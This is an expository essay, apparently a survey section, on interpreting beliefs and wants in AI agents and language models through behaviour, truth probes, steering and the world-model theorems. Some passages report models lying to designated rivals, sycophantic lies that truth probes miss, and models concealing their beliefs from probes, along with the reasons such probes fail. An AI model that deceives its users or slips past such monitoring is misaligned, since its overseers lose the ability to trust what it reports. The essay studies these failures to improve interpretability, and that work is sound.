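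The facts about a system still have to be interpreted, and Davidson and Lewis both relied on a principle of charity to do this. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares that principle with its own proposals for language models. Davidson's interpreter begins by assuming that the subject's beliefs are largely true. Lewis's interpreter ascribes the errors that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. Suppose door A is open, but the agent heard a bolt slide and stays away. Assuming that its beliefs are true suggests that it knows the door is open and dislikes what is behind it. Lewis's principle suggests that it wrongly thinks the door is locked. Davidson could accept the second interpretation too, since he only needs most beliefs to be true, but he would then need something other than truth to choose between the two.

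### Armstrong's unlabelled boxes

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the planner–reward theorems with Mindermann, has extended their argument to agents whose workings are visible. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers what an agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, including its parts and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that identify which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences.

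Complete knowledge of a system at one level doesn't determine the next level. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add parts that do nothing, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. Armstrong gives the example of an agent with a belief module, a preference module and an action selector. Observations update the first two modules, and both feed the action selector. If the labels are erased, the "belief" and "preference" labels could be put back either way round, because the two modules have matching positions in the diagram.

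An interpreter can also redraw the boundaries so that the action selector includes almost everything and the other two modules only pass information along. This is the indifferent planner again, and its description is shorter than that of the sensible division because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins. Armstrong concludes that a preference for simplicity helps to infer an algorithm from behaviour but not to assign the algorithm's labels.

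Making more assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like does help, because each assumption rules out some labellings. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so an observation should have less effect on the preferences module. For humans, one could add that sudden changes of preference tend to accompany personal crises. Armstrong leaves open whether a few such assumptions would be enough, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled in a human brain that even a long list would not separate them.

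One critic replied that a sensible division often makes a description shorter. For example, when two hockey teams change ends after the first period, an account that separates what each team wants from how it plays needs only one change to cover the second period, while an account that mixes them has to be rewritten. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a description most need not be the one between preferences and everything else, and that separating preferences looks natural to people because they already have a theory of mind. He thought the question needed empirical work. The hockey example suggests that such work could look for a labelling that correctly predicts what happens when one feature of the situation changes.

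The algorithm may also have no part that holds preferences. A network trained only to choose doors could store the product, 0.1, without storing either of the two numbers an onlooker would multiply to get it. White-box access would then show that the agent has no separate belief and want about door A, which its choices could never have shown.

### Where a state comes from and what it does

Theories of mental content offer a principled way to label internal states. Chalmers says most of them rely on information, use, or both. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as those of training. Under the use principle, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves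 several possible contents for the same state.

An experimenter could apply the information principle to the two stored numbers by repeatedly locking and unlocking door A in front of the agent. If one number rises to 1 whenever the door is unlocked and falls whenever it is locked, while the other doesn't change, the first number carries information about the lock. That is a reason to call it the credence, even if the experimenter doesn't know what the agent wants.

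Armstrong's assumption about speed needs qualifying. Basic wants, such as a liking for sweet food, change slowly, but the value an agent works out from a basic want and its latest information can change as fast as any belief. For example, when someone swaps the contents of the rooms, the utility of what is behind A changes at once, although the agent's tastes have not changed.

The information a state carries matters here because defining belief and desire only by their role in action is circular. The action-based theory defines desire by reference to belief, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. An interpreter who has already identified a state by its correlation with the lock can hold that state fixed and ask what the agent wants.

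Goldstein and Levinstein also consider theories that require a representation to mirror the structure of what it represents, or to have arisen through a selection process such as training. They argue that language models meet these conditions too. But the conditions concern a representation's content more than the attitude involved, so they are of little help in distinguishing beliefs from wants.

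### What capable agents must know about the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover a model of the agent's environment from its choices alone. This seems at first to make looking inside the agent unnecessary.

The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. The agent receives a goal as an input and then acts. Goals are sequences of steps, or choices between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

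|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent always does as well as possible, and at most about 0.14 if it achieves only half the best possible rate.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose door A sticks, so pulling the handle opens it only some of the time. The observer tells the agent that it can succeed either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3, then more than 2 openings and at most 3 openings must each be more likely than not. This places the probability that a pull opens the door between about 0.26 and 0.35, and using more pulls narrows the range.

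Earlier results showed that an agent's choices alone barely constrain what it might believe. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the goal is known. Richens and colleagues describe three complementary problems. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal, and their own method uses a policy and a goal to find a world model. Their goals also count success equally however the agent achieves it. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the agent secretly values success by the blue button twice as much as success by the red one. When k is 3, blue ("more than 3") succeeds with probability 0.35 and red ("at most 3") with probability 0.65, but doubling 0.35 gives 0.70, so the agent presses blue. It switches to red only when k reaches 4, so the observer estimates 0.4 instead of 0.3.

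This limitation matters for safety because the theorem applies well to an agent that does what it is told, but the worrying case is an agent that pursues something else.

The recovered model also describes the environment, which a competent agent must have got roughly right, but it need not be the agent's own picture. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own picture if one assumes instead that the agent acts nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs. An agent convinced that A is locked would then reveal this by always betting that the door stays shut. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can perform perfectly without revealing any probabilities.

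They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell as the agents managed deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. For the random agents, δ must be below one half. The example with the buttons shows why, since an agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the door.

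None of this shows how an agent uses its knowledge or where its network stores it. To learn that, researchers have to examine the network's internals, and they need a standard for judging what they find.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each comes in degrees.

- **Accuracy.** What researchers decode should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
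- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent. They should survive rephrasing, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

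Accuracy alone is too weak a test because other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-settled questions. A probe might be detecting "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists" instead. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs rather than true ones, since a model trained on falsehoods could have false beliefs that are reasonable given its training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

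Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer should be sure that it is one or the other. However, what most Westerners believe may also be coherent enough to pass. Uniformity would let researchers apply a method that works on questions with known answers to questions without them. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the interpreter's convenience, and a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would in some sense still have beliefs.

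Coherence can help separate belief from want. In Jeffrey's theory, when two propositions are mutually exclusive, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities, while its value is the probability-weighted average of their values. Suppose a readout gives 0.3 for "only door A is open" and 0.4 for "only door B is open". If it gives 0.7 for "exactly one of them is open", it is behaving like a credence, and if it gives 0.36, it is behaving like a value.

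To illustrate what they mean by use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that reads that it is raining, that "you" don't want to get wet, and that the choice is between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it recommends the newspaper. This would be good evidence that the representation guides the advice. But here the prompt supplies the goal, as the observer does in the theorem about world models. When the goal is unknown, the result is much harder to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two models use those beliefs differently.

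Richens and colleagues see a further risk of circularity in such experiments, because requiring an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its picture of the world is close to assuming that it has one. This is a good reason not to build the adaptation into the method. But if the model could have ignored the edit or produced nonsense, a sensible change in its advice is ordinary evidence that it has such a picture.

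### Conditions for a want

Accuracy has no direct counterpart for wants, because a want is not mistaken when the world differs from it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from three conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for both beliefs and desires. These states must have contents that can be true or false of the world, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be mostly true of them. For a desire, the most important generalisation is the link to action that the action-based theory describes.

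Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the conditions to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording what the agent has seen and what it is trying to do. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. Its designers wrote the goal in English and fixed how the program would use it, so reading the file gives structured white-box access almost by construction, but the underlying language model has no such labelled file.

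Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also discuss a longer list, which Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Schroeder. On this approach, a system desires something if it shows enough of the features that rival theories associate with desire, including action, pleasure, attention and judgements of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She makes some if she can, and otherwise her thoughts keep returning to it.

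Attention and judgements of goodness are hard to use as evidence of what someone wants because beliefs affect them too. A frightened person, for example, attends closely to what they believe is dangerous. Action is a better guide, and experiments can test it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* gave models writing tasks in competitions whose results decided some further outcome, and the models did not seem to write better when the outcome was one they had said they preferred. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did improve its essays and grant abstracts. This shows that the models had room to improve, which makes the null result more informative, although effort is only one of the things a want could influence.

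### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four conditions for belief without being a belief. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. An engineer may accept that a cable is live and work accordingly while thinking that it probably isn't. Acceptances affect what a system does, occur in every subject and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so a probe could easily have found an acceptance instead of a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since acceptances depend on what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede think that present probes are far too coarse to detect this difference, and that even designing suitable data would be a research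 project.

They draw the lesson from neuroscience that researchers should study behaviour first. Some electric fish alter their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and scientists mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied those narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

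A possible reply is to combine interventions with varied stakes. Suppose door B is worth 3, what lies behind door A is worth 10, and the agent has a credence of 0.1 that A is locked. Trying A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent tries A. If we add a fine of 100 for trying a locked door, trying A is worth 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent takes B, as it would if it were sure that A is locked. A readout that stays at 0.1 when the fine is added is a candidate for belief. A readout that jumps is tracking an acceptance, or perhaps just the decision.

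Steering gives a second check. Suppose researchers raise the readout from 0.1 to 0.3. If it is a credence, the effect should depend on the fine:

| Fine for trying a locked door | Value of trying A at 0.1 | Value of trying A at 0.3 | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | Still takes A |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | Switches from A to B |
| 100 | −1 | −23 | Still takes B |

If an intervention makes the agent fully accept that A is locked, the agent should take B in every row. The two hypotheses therefore predict different results when there is no fine, and an experiment could decide between them.

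The reply works only if the fine matters to the agent. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot receive a payment and might not care about money if it could, so an experimenter has to know something the model wants before varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede also mention the view that beliefs are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. If that is true of a model, a readout that shifts with context could still be a belief. Making this reply also means accepting much of what Friedman and Duede ask for, since it relies on watching behaviour in varied situations. It does show that researchers can test the question on a network, which they do not do when they train a probe on a list of true and false sentences.

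### Three tests

A method that claims to tell beliefs from wants should pass three tests.

A decoder for belief should track what the system believes while its wants vary, and a decoder for want should track what it wants while its beliefs vary. If the belief is about whether a door is open and the want is about what lies behind it, the data have to include open doors with something nasty behind them and locked doors with something nice. When open doors always lead somewhere pleasant and locked doors never do, one signal will score perfectly as both belief and want.

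Success should include a double dissociation, where one intervention changes a belief but not a want, and another changes the want but not the belief. Showing only one of these is weaker evidence. If an intervention changes how an agent expects a lock to behave but not what the agent wants, a stronger intervention might change its wants too.

The readings should correctly predict what the system will do in situations that weren't used to find the readings, and researchers should write down the predictions beforehand. This is the best protection against labels that fit only the old data.

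An agent thinks door A is locked and dislikes what is behind it. Its credence that A is open is 0.1, and its utility for the contents is −2. Door B is open, and its contents are worth 3. The shared "favourable" signal in the last row marks A as good in every respect, so raising it raises both the credence that A is open and the utility of A's contents.

| What researchers alter | Expects A to open? | Contents it picks if handed a choice | Door it takes | Door it takes once told A is open |
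|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | B's | B | B |
| Belief that A is open, from 0.1 to 1 | Yes | B's | B | B |
| Want for what is behind A, from −2 to 10 | No | A's | B | A |
| Shared "favourable" signal for A | Yes | A's | A | A |

The columns for expectation and contents show the double dissociation. The agent's choice of door before the announcement is misleading on its own, because altering only the belief or only the want leaves that choice at B. Only altering the shared signal changes it, so a researcher who judged success by the size of the effect on behaviour would pick the one signal that fails to separate belief from want. If the researcher swaps the rooms without an announcement, the agent with the altered belief should take A, and the agent with the altered want should take B.

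Unwelcome facts provide the clearest test of whether a signal inside an agent represents belief or means "favourable". If researchers strengthen the signal for the sentence "there is a fire behind door A", the agent should keep away from A if the signal represents belief, but should become keener on the fire if it means "favourable".

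## What probes for truth detect

Truth probes are the most common attempt to read a language model's beliefs from its activations. Researchers build them like the locked-door probe, but use labelled true and false statements that the model should be able to judge, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They usually read the activations at one layer, at the last word or the full stop, because the activations there contain information from the whole sentence. They then test the resulting direction on held-out statements.

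One way to find the direction is logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. Another is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The two directions can differ even when both classify the statements well. If the statements also vary in another property whose direction overlaps with truth, regression changes the probe's direction to separate true from false more cleanly, while the difference between the averages stays the same.

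Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one, so its output is closely related to truth, but with the sign reversed.

### Statements with "not" in them

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to judge whether statements were true from the activations of OPT, a language model from Facebook. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each network on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The networks did well, which suggested that they had picked up something more general than facts about one subject.

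Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions for belief, rebuilt the classifiers for a larger model and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six classifiers did worse than chance. They still did poorly after training on the affirmative version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies.

A probe may fail on negated sentences because it detects a property that accompanies truth only in affirmative ones. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a probe that detects close association could do well on affirmative sentences but would get "Paris is not in France" wrong. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city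 is in and −0.63 for their negations.

"The Geometry of Truth" found that probes generalise better if the training data include statements together with their opposites. In the two larger of the three models it studied, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the false statements are more probable. The models therefore encode something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

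Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. Their prompt gives two Spanish translations, each marked true or false, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels altered false statements true as confidently as it labels unaltered true ones, or the reverse. In the middle-sized model, the direction from the difference between averages scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true ones look false, while the direction from logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 even though it makes a poor truth probe, so a large effect on a model's verdicts is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

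In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the trouble with negation to a second direction. One direction separates true from false statements of either kind, and the other separates them in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. In simplified form:

| Statement | General truth direction | Direction that "not" reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
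| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

Both columns fit the labels in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on those rows could use either. If the second column's signal is stronger in the activations, the probe will rely mostly on it and misclassify the negated statements. When the training data includes all four rows, only the first column fits the labels.

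Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranks their negations almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but ranks them well in later layers. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage in processing when the model has computed the association but not yet applied the "not".

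### Searching without labels

Truth probes that rely on labels are restricted to questions that people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
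2. Record the model's activations for both versions. From each "Yes" activation, subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise, the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
3. Use a probe to turn the two activations into numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions.

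Loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a probe whose two numbers don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by always outputting 0.5 for both versions, so the second term penalises it unless at least one number is low.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
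| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that the outputs aren't credences. Even if the model were 60% confident in "Yes", the probe could lower its loss by moving its outputs towards 1 and 0. The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

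The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for any general bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. A second test put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe can recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give.

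The method assumes that few properties other than truth satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it. For example, if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for questions that contain the letter k, and the reverse for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. The same construction works for "Alice would say yes" and for "the model would like the answer to be yes", so the rule can't separate a belief from a want.

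The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them. Which probe it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two simpler unsupervised methods and many of the probes from contrast-consistent search sorted the prompts by the added word. Subtracting averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" but leaves the next most prominent feature in place. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper, presents a method meant to keep the search from picking up irrelevant features like these.

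### What the signal might be instead

A truth probe might track what the model believes, but it might instead track what most people think, what a particular speaker thinks, what claims would come next in a text of this kind, or the answer the model is about to give. All of these usually match on a list of well-known facts.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether probes detect the truth or a speaker's opinion. They added the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to film reviews at random, and the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt. In a subtler version that avoids this problem, the task was to pick the topic of a text, and the examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was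 about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own would be. Logistic regression trained on labels did well in all their experiments, but it needs people to supply the right answers.

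Labels don't separate truth from common opinion if people agree about every statement in the training data. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether their probes detect what is true or what is "commonly believed". Questions that invite popular misconceptions would be a better test. Farquhar and colleagues tried their unsupervised probes on a set of these. The probes did poorly with an ordinary prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, but a reading of what the model knows shouldn't depend on how an instruction is worded.

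*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model could come to encode truth just by learning to predict text. True statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events that annotators could classify with certainty had not happened, and two events that had not happened occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model should therefore predict text better if it assigns a higher probability to false statements after recognising one.

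Researchers trained a very small transformer on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. Both facts were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a direction separating true from false sequences appeared only after about 7,500. This separation arises because the model's layer adds one pattern for the subject and an opposite pattern for the attribute that belongs to it, so the two largely cancel in a true statement. The next operation rescales the activation to a standard length. When the patterns have cancelled, rescaling enlarges the rest of the activation, and the model predicts the second fact with more confidence.

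This direction encodes whether the current text is reliable, and "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, showed a similar effect, giving the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times more probability after true sentences than after false ones. Adding the model's truth direction to its activations raised the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. These results fit equally well whether the direction encodes a belief about the world or an estimate of what kind of document the model is reading. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

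### The answer the model is about to give

In most training data, the true answer is also the one the model should give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with a letter, and the letter assigned to each value changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

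With allies, the secret value and the required answer are always the same. Training a probe only on allies to detect the truth therefore produces the same probe as training it to detect the required answer, and the training data can't show which of the two it detects. Testing the probe on rivals can, because with rivals the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. For a version of the language model Gemma that lied to every rival, the probe's AUROC at the last layer was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

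A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the secret value from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the information was still there when the model lied. Without this result, someone who expected a truth probe could have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for all of the improvement.

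Testing a probe on more examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. In a related experiment on a Llama model, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally example correctly. On the same rival examples, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The reversal also depended on the layer, since probes trained on allies often read the true value correctly in the middle of the network and reversed it only closer to the output.

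Even the better probe may be detecting a stored copy of the value stated in the prompt rather than a belief. When the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so in that case it wasn't just detecting a copied word. The steering results were less encouraging. In the model that always lied to rivals, adding the better probe's direction made at most 2 out of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In a model that lied because of an instruction, the ally-only probe's direction changed the answers far more than the better probe's direction did.

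### Directions that follow the role

One way to avoid confusing truth with the required answer is to train the probe on cases where they differ. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, but found that the probe's direction still changed its meaning.

In one study, researchers asked Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", added each possible answer in turn, and trained a probe to tell the factual answers from the others. They first tested it on a short conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. The model's accuracy dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the false answers moved to the "factual" end of the probe's direction. A second probe, for ethical answers, reversed as well. Both probes may have been detecting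 which answer the situation called for.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and looked for a direction that gives the right reading with or without the game. They then replayed longer conversations to the model. In one, an AI system discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but even with the added training examples, readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, and the probe placed the false answers on the factual side.

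The model's answers changed along with the readings. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. One could say that the conversation had changed what the model believed. Three further results suggest that the change has more to do with its persona, the character the model is playing:

- In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side.
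- A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings, even though it contained plenty of false claims. The model had told the story without playing a character who believed it.
- When the user announced at the end of the chakra conversation that it had been a test, and the model criticised its own replies, the readings moved much of the way back.

The change was also larger in bigger models. The smallest of the three Gemma 3 models tested changed little, though this may only be because it followed the conversations less well.

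The readings still have some use, since after the chakra conversation they matched what the model would say. They might even be a fair guide to what the character believes. But someone looking for false claims at the "non-factual" end would have missed the ones that the conversation had produced. Steering can go wrong in the same way. A direction that made the model say "yes" more often in an empty conversation made it say "no" more often after the chakra conversation, although it still had its usual effect in the conversation about consciousness.

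Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They took their main readings after giving the model the answer, which makes it hard to check whether the direction influences what the model says. The chakra results are clearer than the consciousness results, because some of the questions about consciousness have disputed answers.

### How strongly an answer is encoded

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define a belief as a representation of a concept that arises in response to a prompt and guides what the model does next. Their measure, Belief Dominance, tracks how strongly the model encodes two competing answers while it reasons about a question. Neither the definition nor the measure involves a comparison with the truth.

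Each reading involves copying an activation from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", where it replaces the activation for "x". The model then continues the text. If it writes about Paris, "Paris" is counted as encoded at that point. An answer's dominance is the share of points, across layers and words, at which it turns up. If the true answer, "Paris", turns up at 60% of the points and the false answer, "New York", at 20%, the difference is 0.40. A negative difference means the false answer dominates.

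The test used questions that each model answers correctly when nothing contradicts that answer, and then added a false claim. The table shows the median difference between the correct answer and the false one.

| What comes with the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer in a neutral sentence, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
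| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The results look partly like belief. A claim has much more effect than a mention, and an encyclopedia has more effect than Reddit. The model also tends to give the answer that dominated its reasoning. To test for a causal link, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded the rejected answer and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. The balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer being promoted, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any movement in that direction as a success, whether or not the model changed its answer.

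The effect of the instructions is harder to reconcile with belief. An instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about the capital of France, so it shouldn't affect a model's credence. But changing the instruction moved the measure about twice as far as changing the source did in Llama, and more than twice as far in Gemma, as we would expect if the measure tracked acceptance.

The measure also detects what the model is representing more directly than whether the model believes it. An activation that produces text about New York shows that the model is representing New York, but the model may be considering the user's claim or rejecting it. Averaging over all the reasoning reduces the influence of passing mentions but can't remove it. The steering result has a similar weakness, because adding an activation that encodes "New York" could make those words more likely without changing what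 the model believes about France.

### New tasks, new wording

How well a truth probe works on new material depends on how that material differs from its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, published in 2026, reports experiments on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lying tended to score ordinary false statements as more truthful than true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Training on all the kinds together produced a direction that worked for all of them, but researchers are unlikely to find such a direction unless they already have examples of the cases they are worried about.

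Probes can also fail on statements that are harder to check than the ones they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using statements that take different numbers of steps to check. A probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore had at least some information about whether those statements were true, but the direction that worked for simpler ones captured little of it. The harder statements are also longer, which could account for part of the difference.

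Truth probes are also sensitive to wording. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the best direction for judging their truth was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrases and typing errors disrupted truth probes. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), switching between formal and informal language in medical questions leaves the truth direction largely intact, but negation and switching to another set of exam questions do not.

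Models that conceal what they believe are the hardest cases for probes. Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that probes lost much of their accuracy on 13 models whose hidden beliefs had been confirmed by a separate check.

### Belief without wants

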